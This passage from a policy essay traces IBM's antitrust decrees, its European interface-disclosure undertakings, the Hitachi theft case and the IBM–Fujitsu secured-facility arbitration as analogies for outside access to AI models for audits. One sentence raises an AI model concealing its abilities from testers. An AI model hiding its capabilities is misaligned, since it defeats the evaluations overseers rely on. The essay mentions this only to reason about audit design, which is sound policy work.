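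An AI auditor is more like a repairer than a PCM such as Memorex or Amdahl. PCMs wanted to replace IBM's machines, while repairers wanted to diagnose faults in them and needed documents and training to do it properly. The decree distinguished between the two by keeping manufacturers' employees out of the training. An AI law could likewise admit outside testers but exclude people who work for rival developers.

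The comparison fails on financial interest. IBM also sold maintenance, so every contract an independent repairer won was one that IBM didn't get. In its *Brief for the United States*, filed in a later appeal, the U.S. Department of Justice called the repairers IBM's competitors and said they had a private interest in keeping the decree. An auditor who doesn't sell anything the developer sells has no such interest, so a request for access looks less self-serving. But antitrust law helped repairers in order to give customers a choice of suppliers, and that reason doesn't apply to such an auditor.

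A bank that owned an IBM computer could also let anyone it chose repair the machine, and IBM had to supply the parts and manuals. Customers can't give an auditor similar access to an AI model that stays on the developer's computers.

### The 1969 suit

In 1969 the government sued IBM again, alleging that it had been monopolizing general-purpose computers since about 1961. The government wanted the court to break up the company. Among other things, it accused IBM of selling "fighting machines", products with unusually low expected profits, and of announcing equipment it was unlikely to deliver on time. The government said both tactics discouraged customers from buying from competitors.

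The government also alleged that IBM engaged in predatory interface manipulation, changing the interfaces on some new products to make competing equipment incompatible or obsolete. On this theory, the PCMs had to keep paying to adapt their products, and they started late because IBM sometimes held back the specifications until it shipped the new machine. By the time a compatible product reached the market, the IBM product it copied was already well into its market life.

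This was an allegation of obstruction. Nearly 37,000 pages into the trial transcript, IBM's lawyer told the judge that he knew of no claim about what product information IBM should give others. He asked whether the government was alleging a breach of the decree's disclosure terms, and the government's lawyer confirmed that it wasn't. The government had complained about late disclosure in its pretrial brief, but it seems to have treated the delay as part of the harm from manipulation rather than as a breach of a separate duty.

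The Department returned to this distinction in 1995, when IBM was trying to end the decree and argued that the 1969 case had already dealt with its interface practices. The Department answered that the earlier case concerned whether IBM had changed particular interfaces to hurt competitors, while ending the decree raised the question of whether IBM could stop disclosing interfaces altogether. The Department was opposing IBM's motion and had an interest in separating the two issues, but the text of the decree supports its reading.

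The government dropped the 1969 suit on January 8, 1982, as "without merit", a phrase IBM was still quoting thirteen years later. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought it was debatable whether IBM had a monopoly, but he found the record "very, very weak" on the unlawful practices the government also had to prove.

Because the government withdrew voluntarily, the court never ruled on the interface allegations. The case is not authority for either side, though the government's decision to give up after so long a trial can't encourage anyone planning a similar suit. Baxter did not accept that the dismissal also settled the older case. When IBM asked him to end the 1956 decree, he declined to do so on the 1969 record alone and authorized an investigation. The Department closed that investigation after IBM failed to produce the information the Department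 had requested.

### How the decree ended

In June 1994, IBM asked the court to end what remained of the decree. The Department of Justice soon agreed to drop the terms on personal computers, where IBM was not dominant and customers could switch easily. It also agreed to drop a rule requiring IBM to offer traded-in machines to used-equipment dealers for 60 days. IBM's prices were usually too high to interest the dealers, so the rule mostly delayed resale, according to the Department's *United States' Memorandum in Support of Partial Termination* (1995). The court ended these terms in January 1996.

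That left mainframes and the AS/400, a line of mid-sized business computers. The Department was more worried about these because it suspected many of their users were still locked in. IBM had also withdrawn from its European undertaking in July 1995, so only the decree still formally required it to disclose interface information.

The Department interviewed 93 customers and about 30 competitors, questioned seven IBM executives under oath and reviewed more than 120,000 pages of documents. It concluded that competition was eroding IBM's power and would keep doing so. In July 1996 it agreed with IBM to phase out the remaining terms, mostly by July 2000 for the AS/400 and July 2001 for mainframes. The delay was meant to protect companies that had relied on the decree when they invested.

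According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum In Support Of Joint Motion* (1996), the court received seven comments. Amdahl, by then the leading maker of compatible mainframes, supported the phase-out as long as the government enforced the decree in the meantime. So did the only IBM customer to comment. The opponents were one anonymous commenter and companies and trade groups that competed with IBM for service work, including ISNI.

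ISNI expected IBM to stop selling parts to ISNI members, and feared that IBM would license its mainframe operating systems only to customers who bought IBM maintenance. Griesa (1997) rejected these objections in *United States v. International Business Machines Corp*. The judge found that repairers got most of their parts by stripping old machines and did not depend on IBM for them. He thought IBM would be foolish to cut the repairers off, because its customers kept track of lifetime repair costs and could buy other computers. None of those customers had joined ISNI's objections.

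Griesa also thought the decree was doing some harm. IBM had kept unneeded parts outlets open because closing them might bring complaints that it was violating the decree. When IBM announced plans in 1987 to close 64 of the 87 parts centers that served independent repairers, the Department investigated until IBM settled with the companies that had complained. In forty years the Department never brought an enforcement action under the decree, so pressure from complaints and investigations may have been much of its practical effect.

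ISNI appealed and lost in December 1998. The Second Circuit assessed ISNI's fears under the law on tying, which means requiring customers to buy one product to get another. Cabranes (1998) wrote in *U.S. v. International Business Machines Corp.* that the trial judge had not gone through every element of an illegal tie but had shown that a necessary one was missing. ISNI appeared to have relied on evidence the government had gathered and offered none of its own.

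Some of Griesa's reasons would not apply to an AI auditor. One was that repairers no longer needed IBM's cooperation because scrapped IBM machines were plentiful, but an auditor has no other source for the weights of an unreleased model. The way the decree ended is more worrying for auditors, because IBM and the government decided that it had served its purpose, and the people who still relied on it could only object.

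### What a decree reached by consent can prove

The Department argued in 1995 that a court could have imposed the same terms without IBM's agreement. After finding a violation, a federal court may forbid similar conduct that it can fairly expect from the defendant, and this could have covered computers as well as tabulating machines. Much of the IBM decree also followed one that a court imposed on the United Shoe Machinery Corporation in 1953, after the company lost at trial. The Supreme Court upheld the United Shoe decree in 1954, so a company could face similar terms without agreeing to them.

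But United Shoe had lost its case, while IBM settled before a judgment. IBM later pointed to internal documents in which government lawyers had expressed doubts about their own evidence. The Department called the doubts irrelevant because IBM had given up its right to test the evidence when it settled. That was a good answer to a company trying to get out of its settlement, but because the evidence was never tested, nobody knows whether the government would have won.

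Both sides also had reasons to settle that were unrelated to whether outsiders deserved manuals. IBM avoided a finding of liability that private plaintiffs could have used against it in suits for triple damages. The government gave up its chance of breaking up the company and got terms with no end date. The Supreme Court has held that judges must read a consent decree as the parties wrote it, not as they might have written it if the government had proved its case. Any one clause, such as the one on repair manuals, therefore may not reflect what the law would have required.

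The decree is better evidence about remedies. It shows that a court can order a company to train outsiders and give them technical documents, and that the company can operate under such an order for decades. But if the defendant does not consent, a court has to find a violation before it can order a remedy, and neither of the government's cases against IBM established that refusing to inform outsiders was a violation.

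## The European settlements: interface disclosure in 1984 and maintenance in 2011

IBM's American rivals did better in Brussels than in US courts. Several complained to the European Commission, which enforced competition rules in the European Economic Community (EEC), and in 1974 the Commission began investigating IBM's marketing. In 1984, IBM promised that within four months of announcing a new mainframe, it would tell competitors how to connect to it. *Common Market Competition Policy as a Strategic Planning Issue for Transnational Firms* (Raines, 1984) states that no government body had previously got IBM to accept such a schedule.

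The Commission applied a different kind of law from the Sherman Act. Article 86 of the EEC Treaty banned the abuse of a dominant position. The Commission cared very little how a company had become dominant and looked instead at how it then treated its customers and competitors. The Commission could also investigate, bring charges and issue a decision itself, without first persuading a judge or jury.

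### The complaints and the charges

Raines lists five complainants: Memorex, Amdahl, National Advanced Systems, Magnuson and Four-Phase Systems. All five were subsidiaries of US companies. Vickers counts seven complaints, perhaps because some computer users complained as well.

Amdahl sold processors that ran IBM's software, so it needed to know how IBM's next programs would interact with the hardware. It accused IBM of spreading "fear, uncertainty, and doubt" ("fud" in the industry) by announcing new programs without explaining how they worked with the processor. Until a program shipped, IBM's salesmen could let customers worry that it might not run properly on an Amdahl machine. The complainants also said that IBM was slow to update and correct its software for customers who used other companies' hardware.

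The Commission sent IBM its statement of objections on December 19, 1980. The document was 378 pages long, or 1,150 with its appendices, and accused IBM of four abuses:

- **Withholding interface information.** IBM did not tell competitors about changes to its interfaces until it delivered the new product.
- **Memory bundling.** IBM included main memory in the price of its System/370 processors, which made it hard for other companies to sell memory to the same customers.
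- **Software bundling.** IBM also included basic software in the price.
- **Refusing installation services.** IBM would not supply its Installation Productivity Options, which helped customers install certain IBM programs, to people who used another company's processor.

IBM tried to end the case before answering the charges. In March 1981 it asked the Court of Justice, the Community's highest court, to annul the statement of objections. IBM said the statement was too unclear to answer and that the Commission's members had not approved it together, which IBM claimed the law required. It also argued that the Commission was interfering in American affairs, because most of the conduct had taken place in the United States and was still before the courts there.

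Slynn (1981), advising the judges in *Opinion of Advocate General Sir Gordon Slynn*, had some sympathy for IBM's view that a court should be able to stop a clearly unlawful procedure early, but he did not think IBM could challenge a statement of objections. The judges agreed. The Court of Justice's *International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of the European Communities* (1981) describes the statement as a preparatory step that did not compel IBM to change its marketing practices. IBM could raise all its arguments later if the Commission decided against it. The court dismissed the action that November and ordered IBM to pay the costs, including those of Memorex, which had joined the case on the Commission's side.

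The judges therefore never considered whether withholding interfaces was an abuse. A citation to a European court judgment against IBM from this period probably refers to this one, which is about when a company may sue the Commission.

### The argument over lead time

IBM had filed its 960-page defense on August 31, 1981, denying that it was dominant. It complained that the Commission's focus on a market for IBM and IBM-compatible equipment would divide the industry into hundreds of separate markets. It wanted the Commission to consider data processing as a whole, where IBM estimated its share at roughly 30 percent. IBM had won the Telex appeal with a similar argument.

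On interfaces, IBM relied on the lead-time argument that Judge Conti had accepted in Memorex's case. Its defense included diagrams of the inside of a Rubik's Cube to illustrate how much an interface could reveal about a design. IBM called the cube's interfaces the essence of the design.

According to Raines, the remedy IBM feared most was having to disclose a product's interface details on the day it announced the product. IBM reminded the Commission that several American judges had ruled that it did not have to disclose them before the product shipped.

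The Commission also thought competitors had less reason to develop new products if they could not find out what those products would have to connect to. It was worried about customers too. IBM sometimes announced a machine as much as 18 months before shipping it. In the meantime, buyers would put off buying compatible equipment because they couldn't be sure it would work with the new machine, so one announcement could halt these purchases in much of the European market.

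IBM's own history partly supports the Commission. A Commission official told Raines that IBM had published the System/360's principles of operation well before shipping it, and had ended this practice as it became dominant. So IBM launched its riskiest product without the protection it later called essential. But in 1964 there was hardly a plug-compatible industry to use the information, and by 1981 IBM had much more to lose from early disclosure. The Commission never published a decision, so it never gave a full public answer to the lead-time argument.

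The US government took IBM's side. Soon after dropping the American case in January 1982, William Baxter personally appealed to Commission officials at a meeting in Paris to curb the European one. Raines could not tell whether his appeal had any effect. The US also sent an official observer to the Commission's hearings. Judge Edelstein, who had presided over the American case, wrote to Baxter accusing him of timing the dismissal to help IBM abroad. IBM reminded the Community that it had 87,000 European employees and bought from 50,000 European suppliers.

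### What IBM promised

The Commission held a hearing in February 1982 and then sent IBM proposed remedies that covered only interface information and memory bundling. Informal talks began in April 1983 while the formal case continued. In June 1984 the Commission submitted a draft decision to an advisory committee of experts from the member states. IBM signed its undertaking on August 1, before the Commission could issue the decision.

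Vickers describes the main terms:

| Subject | What IBM undertook to do |
|---|---|
| New System/370 hardware | Supply interface information within 120 days of announcing the product, or when it became generally available if that was earlier |
| New System/370 software | Supply interface information as soon as the interfaces were reasonably stable |
| Networks | Supply the information competitors needed to connect their systems and networks to IBM's through Systems Network Architecture, IBM's rules for communication between machines |
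| Product design | Nothing: IBM would supply only what a competitor needed to attach its product |
| Certain unique interfaces | Nothing, if the connection was unique to subsystems of two particular products |
| Price | IBM could charge a reasonable, nondiscriminatory royalty for proprietary information protected by intellectual property law |
| Main memory | Offer System/370 processors with no more memory than was necessary for testing |

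The undertaking addressed Conti's worry about exposing IBM's designs. It separated the information needed to attach a product from information about how IBM's own product worked inside, and it exempted unique interfaces because they were the most likely to reveal a design. This compromise let IBM keep a connection secret if only two IBM products used it, even if a competitor wanted to replace one of them.

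The software term was also looser than the hardware term. A competitor could tell whether IBM was late in disclosing a hardware interface by counting the days, but whether a software interface was "reasonably stable" was a matter of judgment. IBM knew more than anyone else about how stable its software was. The looser term had some justification, because programmers keep changing a new program until late in its development, and an interface that IBM was about to alter would not have helped a competitor much.

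IBM's chairman, John Opel, told reporters that the undertaking did not require "significant changes in how we do business", according to The Press' *IBM to help others* (1984). He said that IBM would not have to give out any more than it already had to meet its customers' needs. Opel had an obvious reason to reassure shareholders. He may have been right about the amount of information, but competitors had complained most about the timing of its disclosure.

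### How the timetable worked

IBM announced its Sierra series of mainframes in February 1985 and did not plan to ship any until late that year at the earliest. Under its old policy, competitors would have had to wait until the first shipment for the technical details. Anders and Hudson (1985) reported in *Six European Computer Makers Reach Accord Aimed at Competing With IBM* that the undertaking required IBM to disclose them by mid-June. This gave competitors the details at least about four months earlier.

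This might not have been enough to match IBM's launch. The Commission expected early disclosure to let competitors release their products at the same time as IBM. A company that received the Sierra details in June could have come close if it needed six months to build a compatible device, but one that needed a year would still have been late, though by less than before.

Under the undertaking, IBM still chose when to announce a product, and the interface information was not due until the product became available or 120 days had passed since the announcement. IBM could therefore have avoided early disclosure by waiting to announce a product until it was nearly ready to ship. But customers would not then have postponed other purchases to wait for it, which was the advantage Amdahl complained about. To keep that advantage, IBM had to announce early and therefore disclose early.

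The same timetable would be much less useful to someone who wanted to test an AI model before release. Developers often announce a model on the day they make it available, so a rule like IBM's wouldn't require them to give outsiders information until that day. A pre-release testing law would need to set its deadline from an earlier event, such as the end of training, which outsiders can't easily observe.

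### Monitoring and results

A week after the Sierra announcement, IBM said nobody had yet asked for more details. Colin Overbury, the Commission official in charge of computer competition, conceded that at this stage the undertaking might not be "very useful". The British computer maker ICL thought further information about Sierra would be of "limited value" to it. European companies had few products that competed with IBM's largest mainframes, and industry analysts expected Amdahl, Control Data and Fujitsu to make the most use of the disclosures.

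This was awkward for European politicians who wanted a stronger European-owned computer industry. It was less of a problem for competition policy, since European customers could benefit from buying an Amdahl machine just as they could from a French or British one. It was also too early to judge, as IBM still had almost four months to supply the Sierra information.

By December 1988, competitors had requested about 700 pieces of technical information, roughly 160 a year, and Commission officials said these companies were satisfied with how the undertaking had worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Extends EC Antitrust Settlement*. The Commission had reviewed the arrangement every year and kept its case against IBM suspended, so it could threaten to resume proceedings if IBM stopped cooperating. The number of requests suggests that competitors found the information useful, but the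 report of their satisfaction came from the officials who ran the arrangement and were not neutral.

Amdahl's 1986 agreement with IBM may have been another result of the undertaking, if Platform Solutions was right to link the two.

IBM had the right to end the undertaking on a year's notice, starting in January 1989. Its competitors were nervous about this, and the competition commissioner, Peter Sutherland, pressed IBM to continue. IBM agreed to extend the undertaking indefinitely but kept its right to withdraw. In a joint statement, IBM and the Community called the settlement an "effective vehicle" for resolving questions about connecting competing machines, as the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Extends Pact to Aid European Firms* reported.

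The settlement had not reduced IBM's dominance, though. IBM still supplied about a third of Western Europe's computer hardware, software and services, according to The Wall Street Journal's *IBM to Extend Antitrust Accord With EC Commission Beyond '90* (1988), close to its share when it signed in 1984. The newspaper thought IBM had accepted the extension partly because it had little to lose. A steady share doesn't prove that the disclosures failed, since customers may still have got better or cheaper compatible equipment. But that steady share and IBM's willingness to keep disclosing four years later undermine its warning that early disclosure would stifle competition and innovation.

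In July 1994 IBM said it would end the undertaking. It argued that its commitments were no longer necessary in an age of "open" computer systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM to Terminate European Accord*. The argument had some merit, because customers could increasingly combine equipment from different makers. But the US Justice Department still suspected that many mainframe customers were locked in. The undertaking ended in July 1995, after the year's notice. IBM did not have to convince a court that circumstances had changed, which it would have needed to do to end the American decree without the government's consent.

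### Complaints from a new generation

Amdahl and Hitachi stopped making IBM-compatible mainframes in 2000, which left IBM as the only manufacturer. New companies tried to compete using software that let ordinary servers run programs written for IBM mainframes. Chin's *Refusals to License and Installed-Base Opportunism in the Mainframe Computer Industry* describes the dispute from the American side, relying largely on T3 Technologies' court complaint.

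T3 sold the tServer, a small system for customers who did not need a full-sized mainframe. Its software came from Fundamental Software, which had licensed IBM's patents. When IBM replaced its older mainframe operating system with z/OS, it refused to license the technology Fundamental needed to keep up. T3 then turned to Platform Solutions, whose software ran on Hewlett-Packard servers. T3 said that IBM refused Platform Solutions the patents and interface information it needed, and would license z/OS only to customers who bought or kept an IBM mainframe.

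The complaint alleged both that IBM withheld interface information, a practice it had agreed to change in 1984, and that it tied its operating system to its hardware by refusing to license it to anyone without an IBM mainframe. A competitor with complete interface information could still have no customers if IBM didn't let them run the operating system on the competitor's machines. An AI auditor could have a similar problem if a developer supplied technical documents but didn't let the auditor run the model.

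Platform Solutions, T3 and TurboHercules, a French company that promoted an open-source mainframe emulator, also complained about IBM to the European Commission. Vickers notes that in late 2007, soon after Microsoft lost its European case over interoperability information, the Commission received a complaint that IBM was refusing to supply interface information about its mainframes. IBM bought Platform Solutions in 2008. The Commission later investigated whether IBM was tying its mainframe hardware to its operating system, but closed that case in 2011 after the three companies then involved dropped their complaints, Datamation reported.

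The closure left no ruling on whether IBM had done anything wrong. It also shows a weakness in relying on complaints to enforce access. IBM could buy a competitor, and competitors could drop their complaints when continuing no longer served their interests, even though the public might still have wanted an answer. A law on AI audits would have the same weakness if it relied on complaints from individual auditors, particularly those who hoped to work for the developer again.

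### Spare parts and technical information

The Commission got further with maintenance, adopting a preliminary assessment on August 1, 2011 that IBM might be dominant in supplying certain inputs that repair companies needed to maintain IBM mainframes. According to Mondaq, the Commission thought IBM might have abused this position by imposing unreasonable conditions on competing maintenance companies, which were also IBM's customers.

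IBM disagreed with the assessment but offered to settle by making certain spare parts and technical information available on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms for five years. The European Commission (2011) published the offer in September and asked for comments. Agence Europe's *IBM undertakes to provide mainframe parts* (2011) reported that interested companies had one month to respond. Later that year the Commission accepted IBM's commitments and made them legally binding, so IBM risked a fine if it broke them.

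IBM's similar obligations to American repairers had ended in 2001, partly because Judge Griesa trusted the market to protect them. Ten years later the Commission suspected that IBM was treating repairers unreasonably in Europe. This suggests that Griesa may have put too much faith in the market, especially since two of IBM's main competitors had left it by then. It does not prove him wrong, because the Commission's view was only preliminary and unreasonable conditions are not the same as a complete refusal.

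The 2011 commitments had a firmer legal basis than the 1984 undertaking. IBM could end the undertaking on a year's notice, and the Commission would then have had to revive an old case and prove it. In 2011, IBM was committed for the full five years, and the Commission could punish a breach without first proving the original abuse. This made it safer for repair companies to invest in staff and equipment, though five years is short for customers who may keep a mainframe for decades.

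### The value of a settlement without a decision

Neither settlement is strong legal authority for making a company admit outsiders. In 1984 IBM denied that it was dominant, and the Commission made no final finding that it had broken the law. The public record consisted mainly of a three-page note and the text of the undertaking. These documents show that IBM accepted 120 days, but not whether the law required 120 days or any disclosure at all. The 2011 commitments rested on a preliminary assessment that IBM disputed and no court reviewed.

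The terms of a settlement also depend on what each side thinks it can get. By 1984 IBM had spent more than three years fighting the case, and a promise to disclose would avoid an adverse decision and perhaps a fine. The Commission avoided an appeal that might have taken years and could have failed in court. Vickers, who had worked on IBM's defense, thought the accusation about interfaces was more arguable than the one about memory, particularly if the Commission had made it years earlier. He considered the result broadly reasonable and saw it as an advantage that it made interfaces somewhat more open without creating "unfortunate precedents". His view gives little support to anyone citing the settlement as a precedent for compulsory AI audits.

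The undertaking is more useful than the 1956 decree to people drafting an access law. The decree gave outsiders a right to documents that IBM had already prepared for other people. The undertaking went further by setting a deadline for new information, defining the purpose for which competitors could have it, and allowing IBM to charge for some of it. When the Commission later pursued Microsoft, it cited the IBM case as a sign that competitors might need timely access even to information protected by intellectual property law. It also said it had distinguished interfaces from internal design in both cases.

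An AI auditor, however, may need what IBM was allowed to withhold. To check how a model responds to dangerous requests, an auditor can work with black-box access and instructions for connecting to the system, which is fairly close to what IBM had to provide. Finding out whether the model is concealing its abilities may require white-box access, which is much closer to the product design that the undertaking let IBM keep to itself.

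## Hitachi, Fujitsu and the secured facility

The European undertaking let IBM keep the internal design of its products secret. Fujitsu got more access through a private arbitration, which gave some of its staff the right to read the source code (the form in which programmers write a program) of IBM's mainframe operating system, the software that controls the computer and that customers' own programs depend on. Hitachi had earlier tried to get IBM's secrets by paying for stolen documents.

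### Hitachi and the stolen workbooks

Hitachi's mainframes ran IBM's programs, so Hitachi had to keep up with IBM's changes. In October 1981 IBM announced a new operating system, MVS/XA. Adjusting to it could take a competitor six months to a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Spy charges strain US-Japan relations*. Michael Solomon, whose public relations firm had many Japanese clients, told the newspaper that the Japanese seemed more interested in compatibility than in IBM's technology itself.

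By then Hitachi already had some of IBM's confidential documents. Marvin Wolf gives a detailed account in *The Japanese Conspiracy*, a chapter of which Maryland congresswoman Bentley read into the Congressional Record (Bentley, 1989). Wolf was hostile to Japanese companies, as his title suggests, but his version of the plea and the fines agrees with the news reports. He writes that ten of the 27 workbooks describing IBM's next mainframes left IBM in November 1980, and that a set reached Hitachi the following summer.

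IBM found out because a Hitachi engineer, Kenji Hayashi, mentioned the workbooks to Maxwell Paley, a consultant who had spent 21 years at IBM. Paley was offering him a legitimate report on the new machines. Hayashi said he didn't need it, listed the volumes he had, and asked for the others. Paley told IBM, and that October, in Tokyo, Hayashi handed Paley three of the workbooks, which an IBM security officer identified as stolen.

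IBM went to the FBI, which was already running a front company in California to investigate the trade in stolen electronics. For about seven months, FBI agents supplied Hitachi with IBM documents, software and hardware. They arrested Hayashi in June 1982, when he and two colleagues came to collect more documents after arranging a payment of $495,000, according to Time's *Now, from the FBI*. The FBI accused twelve Hitachi employees in all, and five from Mitsubishi Electric in a separate, smaller scheme. Hitachi said its employees had taken the front company for a legitimate research firm. Wolf says the FBI's tapes show that the employees knew they were breaking the law.

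Much of what Hitachi bought was about to go on sale. In the chapter that Bentley read out, Hitachi pays $250,000 for a program that it could have bought openly a few months later for $100,000. IBM eventually refused to supply the FBI with more material, partly because Hitachi would soon be able to buy most of the rest. Hitachi was largely paying for a few months of lead time, which is what Memorex had asked Judge Conti to give it.

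Hitachi filed five binders of motions arguing that IBM had set it up, with the government's help, to damage a competitor, but pleaded guilty before the judge could hear them. On February 8, 1983, the judge fined the company $10,000, Hayashi $10,000 and another employee $4,000, and sent nobody to jail.

The case concerned stolen secrets, not a right to compatibility. Hitachi kept selling compatible computers, and Wolf says its sales rose in the months after the scandal broke.

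IBM and Hitachi settled the civil suit in early fall 1983. By Wolf's account, Hitachi agreed to return the stolen material and name everyone who had offered it IBM secrets. It also agreed to let IBM inspect all its new data-processing products before their release for the next five years. Wolf describes these terms without quoting the agreement, so the exact scope of the inspection right is uncertain.

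If he is right, the settlement gave an outsider access to unreleased products, which is what many AI auditors want. But the outsider was IBM, the dominant company in the market, and Hitachi accepted the inspections after admitting a crime against it. The inspections presumably let IBM look for its own secrets in Hitachi's machines and gave Hitachi no right to IBM's interface information.

Hitachi also agreed in 1983 to pay IBM for using operating-system software, according to Arioka's (有岡) mid-1990s Japanese article on arbitration, *ADRとしての仲裁と仲裁の国際紛争解決機能*. Hitachi kept selling compatible machines but gradually relied on them less.

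### A dispute over copying

Fujitsu started developing its IBM-compatible M series in 1971 and first shipped an operating system for it in 1976. Stork's *The Use of Arbitration in Copyright Disputes* (1987) says that IBM did not register copyrights in its own operating systems until 1978, and treats the earlier software as having been in the public domain. IBM claimed copyright in later versions, but as late as 1982 no US court had decided whether copyright covered operating systems.

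It was also hard to tell copying from compatibility. A compatible operating system has to accept the same requests from customers' programs as IBM's does, and return the same results. Japanese manufacturers worked out what their systems had to do partly from the manuals IBM gave its customers. Arioka thinks this made their systems likely to resemble IBM's in wording and logical structure.

In October 1982 IBM accused Fujitsu of copying. Fujitsu replied that it had designed its operating system itself and used only IBM technology that was in the public domain. It also said that much of IBM's software had become an industry standard and that IBM was trying to eliminate a competitor.

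IBM had reasons not to sue, though Stork is partly guessing at them. The government had dropped its antitrust case only months earlier, and IBM still had about 70 percent of the mainframe market, so a lawsuit that ruined a major rival could have caused new antitrust trouble. The case might also have ended up in Japan, where copyright gave programs less protection. Japan's trade ministry was considering a law that would let it force software owners to grant licenses.

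IBM and Fujitsu settled privately in July 1983. Fujitsu paid for its past use of certain programs without admitting to infringing IBM's copyrights, and agreed to pay license fees for future sales. IBM gave up its claims. Each company also agreed to give the other the interface information it provided to customers who licensed its programs.

The agreement was too vague to last. It didn't clearly define which IBM material Fujitsu could use to develop software, or what Fujitsu would pay for it. Fujitsu promised to respect IBM's intellectual property, but the agreement left open whether American or Japanese law defined that property. The arbitrators later blamed the failure on the lack of adequate procedures for using IBM's information and paying for it.

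The agreement was clearer about how to resolve disputes. Executives from both companies would try first, and any dispute they couldn't settle in sixty days would go to binding arbitration. In July 1985 IBM demanded arbitration, accusing Fujitsu of violating its rights again. George Conrades, who ran IBM's business in Asia, told reporters that some competitors could charge less because they misappropriated software that other companies had paid to develop. He said he wasn't referring to Fujitsu in particular, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Firm Takes Rival to Arbitration*.

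The accusation hurt Fujitsu long before anyone ruled on it. Siemens, the German electronics company, had been selling Fujitsu's operating system in Europe under its own name. In 1986, Tech Monitor reported, Siemens became so nervous about IBM that it stopped marketing the program and advised users to sign up for IBM's. European customers had never complained about the software's quality, but they worried that IBM might sue them for using it.

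### Where the arbitrators got their power

IBM chose John Jones, a computer systems expert and retired railroad executive, as an arbitrator, and Fujitsu chose Robert Mnookin, a law professor at Stanford. The first sessions resembled a trial, with six to ten lawyers on each side and 25 to 40 company officers in the room, and made little progress. The arbitrators then worked with fewer people. A computer science professor spent four days teaching the arbitrators about the technology, and each company held seminars to explain its side.

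IBM claimed that hundreds of Fujitsu's programs infringed its copyrights. The arbitrators decided not to compare them all with IBM's, because that would have taken an enormous amount of work and Fujitsu still would not have known what it could do in future programs. They concentrated on finding a way for Fujitsu to keep writing compatible software.

A court would have had more trouble doing this. Stork points out that a copyright suit typically ends with the defendant cleared, or with damages and an order to stop infringing. The plaintiff does not usually have to give the defendant access to more of its work. But arbitrators get their authority from the parties, who can let them impose almost any remedy the parties could have agreed on themselves.

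IBM and Fujitsu extended this authority in February 1987, after settling only some of the issues. In the Washington Agreement, they empowered Mnookin and Jones to impose a license if necessary to resolve the rest. They also asked the arbitrators to design rules for the companies' relationship over the next ten years and to settle related disputes until 2002 (Bühring-Uhle, 1991, *The IBM–Fujitsu Arbitration*). IBM had therefore agreed to the power the arbitrators used seven months later, when they ordered it to open its source code to a competitor.

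Even the arbitration clause had only recently become safe to rely on. American courts had often refused to let arbitrators decide whether a patent or copyright was valid, because they considered this a public question for federal judges. Congress approved arbitration of patent disputes in August 1982, and the law took effect five months before IBM and Fujitsu settled. In 1987 a federal appeals court applied the same approach to copyright.

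Once the companies had agreed to arbitrate, they could not easily back out. A US court can set aside an arbitrator's award only on a few grounds, such as fraud, bias, or arbitrators exceeding their powers. IBM would have had trouble arguing that Mnookin and Jones had exceeded their powers, because it had authorized a compulsory license in writing.

The arbitrators issued their main order on September 15, 1987. It ended all disputes over software that Fujitsu had already released and let Fujitsu's customers keep using that software. A single payment would replace the royalties in the 1983 agreement. The order also created the secured facility, which would stay open for five to ten years. Tech Monitor reported that the arbitrators made no finding that Fujitsu had behaved improperly.

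They announced this in full-page newspaper advertisements in Japan and the United States, which was unusual for a private arbitration. Arioka suggests that the companies probably wanted to reassure mainframe customers. Secret hearings on the price and the detailed rules continued until November 1988.

### How the secured facility worked

The arbitrators tried to separate what an IBM program did from how it did it. Suppose a customer's payroll program asked the operating system to open a file. Fujitsu needed to know the form of the request and of the reply, called interface information, or the payroll program would not run on its system. It didn't need to know how IBM's code found the file. That was part of IBM's design and had to stay in the secured facility.

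**Setting up.** Fujitsu established the facility in Japan. The arbitrators approved it and appointed Eisuke Ikuta as its independent administrator, Tech Monitor reported.

IBM had to deliver the source code and licensed manuals (documents it supplied only under a license) that Fujitsu requested. It did not have to deliver anything until the software was on general release, so it kept its lead time. In this respect, Fujitsu got less than the 1984 undertaking gave makers of compatible hardware.

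Only specified Fujitsu employees could examine IBM's material, and they could not otherwise work on software development, because a programmer who had read IBM's code might later reproduce parts of it, perhaps without realizing it. Engineers call this separation a clean room. One group studies the original and describes what a compatible program must do, and another group that has never seen the original writes the new program.

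The readers recorded what they learned on forms called survey sheets, which could include only the kinds of interface information the arbitrators had specified. Fujitsu could use this information for three purposes: running application programs written for IBM's system, communicating with IBM systems, and sharing a limited amount of data with them on disks. The readers could not record a program's structure, its detailed design, or the connections between its internal parts.

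Neutral staff checked each sheet against the arbitrators' instructions before it left the facility. IBM therefore did not have to trust Fujitsu to decide what counted as an interface, and Fujitsu could avoid showing IBM's engineers which features it was working on. But the staff could check only what was on paper. IBM still had to rely on Fujitsu to keep the readers away from Fujitsu's programmers, so that they could not pass on what they remembered.

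Fujitsu could take approved sheets back to its developers and use the information on them, and IBM could not later claim that this use infringed a copyright. The 1983 agreement had not given Fujitsu this immunity. The immunity applied to the information on the sheets, so it presumably would not have protected a Fujitsu programmer who had copied IBM's code from somewhere else.

The arbitrators could penalize either company for breaking the rules, and nobody could appeal their rulings to a court. This made enforcement much faster than a new lawsuit would have been, but it also gave a lot of power to two people the companies could not easily replace.

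Outside the facility, either company could analyze the other's object code, the form of a program that computers run and people find hard to read, and consult manuals that did not require a license. It then had to submit for review the interface information it planned to use. Both companies intended to do this. IBM also had the right to set up its own facility for reading Fujitsu's source code, but said it had no plans to.

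The arbitrators also tried to reduce the need for such searches by setting standards that required the manuals to identify the interfaces other programs could use and to warn customers against using anything else as an interface.

### What it cost and when it ended

In 1988 the arbitrators put Fujitsu's total payments to IBM at $833.2 million. Tech Monitor broke the total down as follows:

| Payment | Millions of dollars |
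|---|---|
| Distribution and use of IBM-related programs before 1983 | 65.0 |
| Distribution and use of those programs and their successors, 1983–1987 | 406.2 |
| Estimated payments toward a paid-up license since 1987 | 124.8 |
| Balance due in late 1988 | 237.2 |
| Total | 833.2 |

Fujitsu had paid more than half of this money under the 1983 agreement, without the public knowing. The arbitrators decided that Fujitsu had overpaid by $33.9 million in those years and credited that amount toward the new license. Adding the credit to the last two payments in the table suggests that the arbitrators priced the license at about $396 million.

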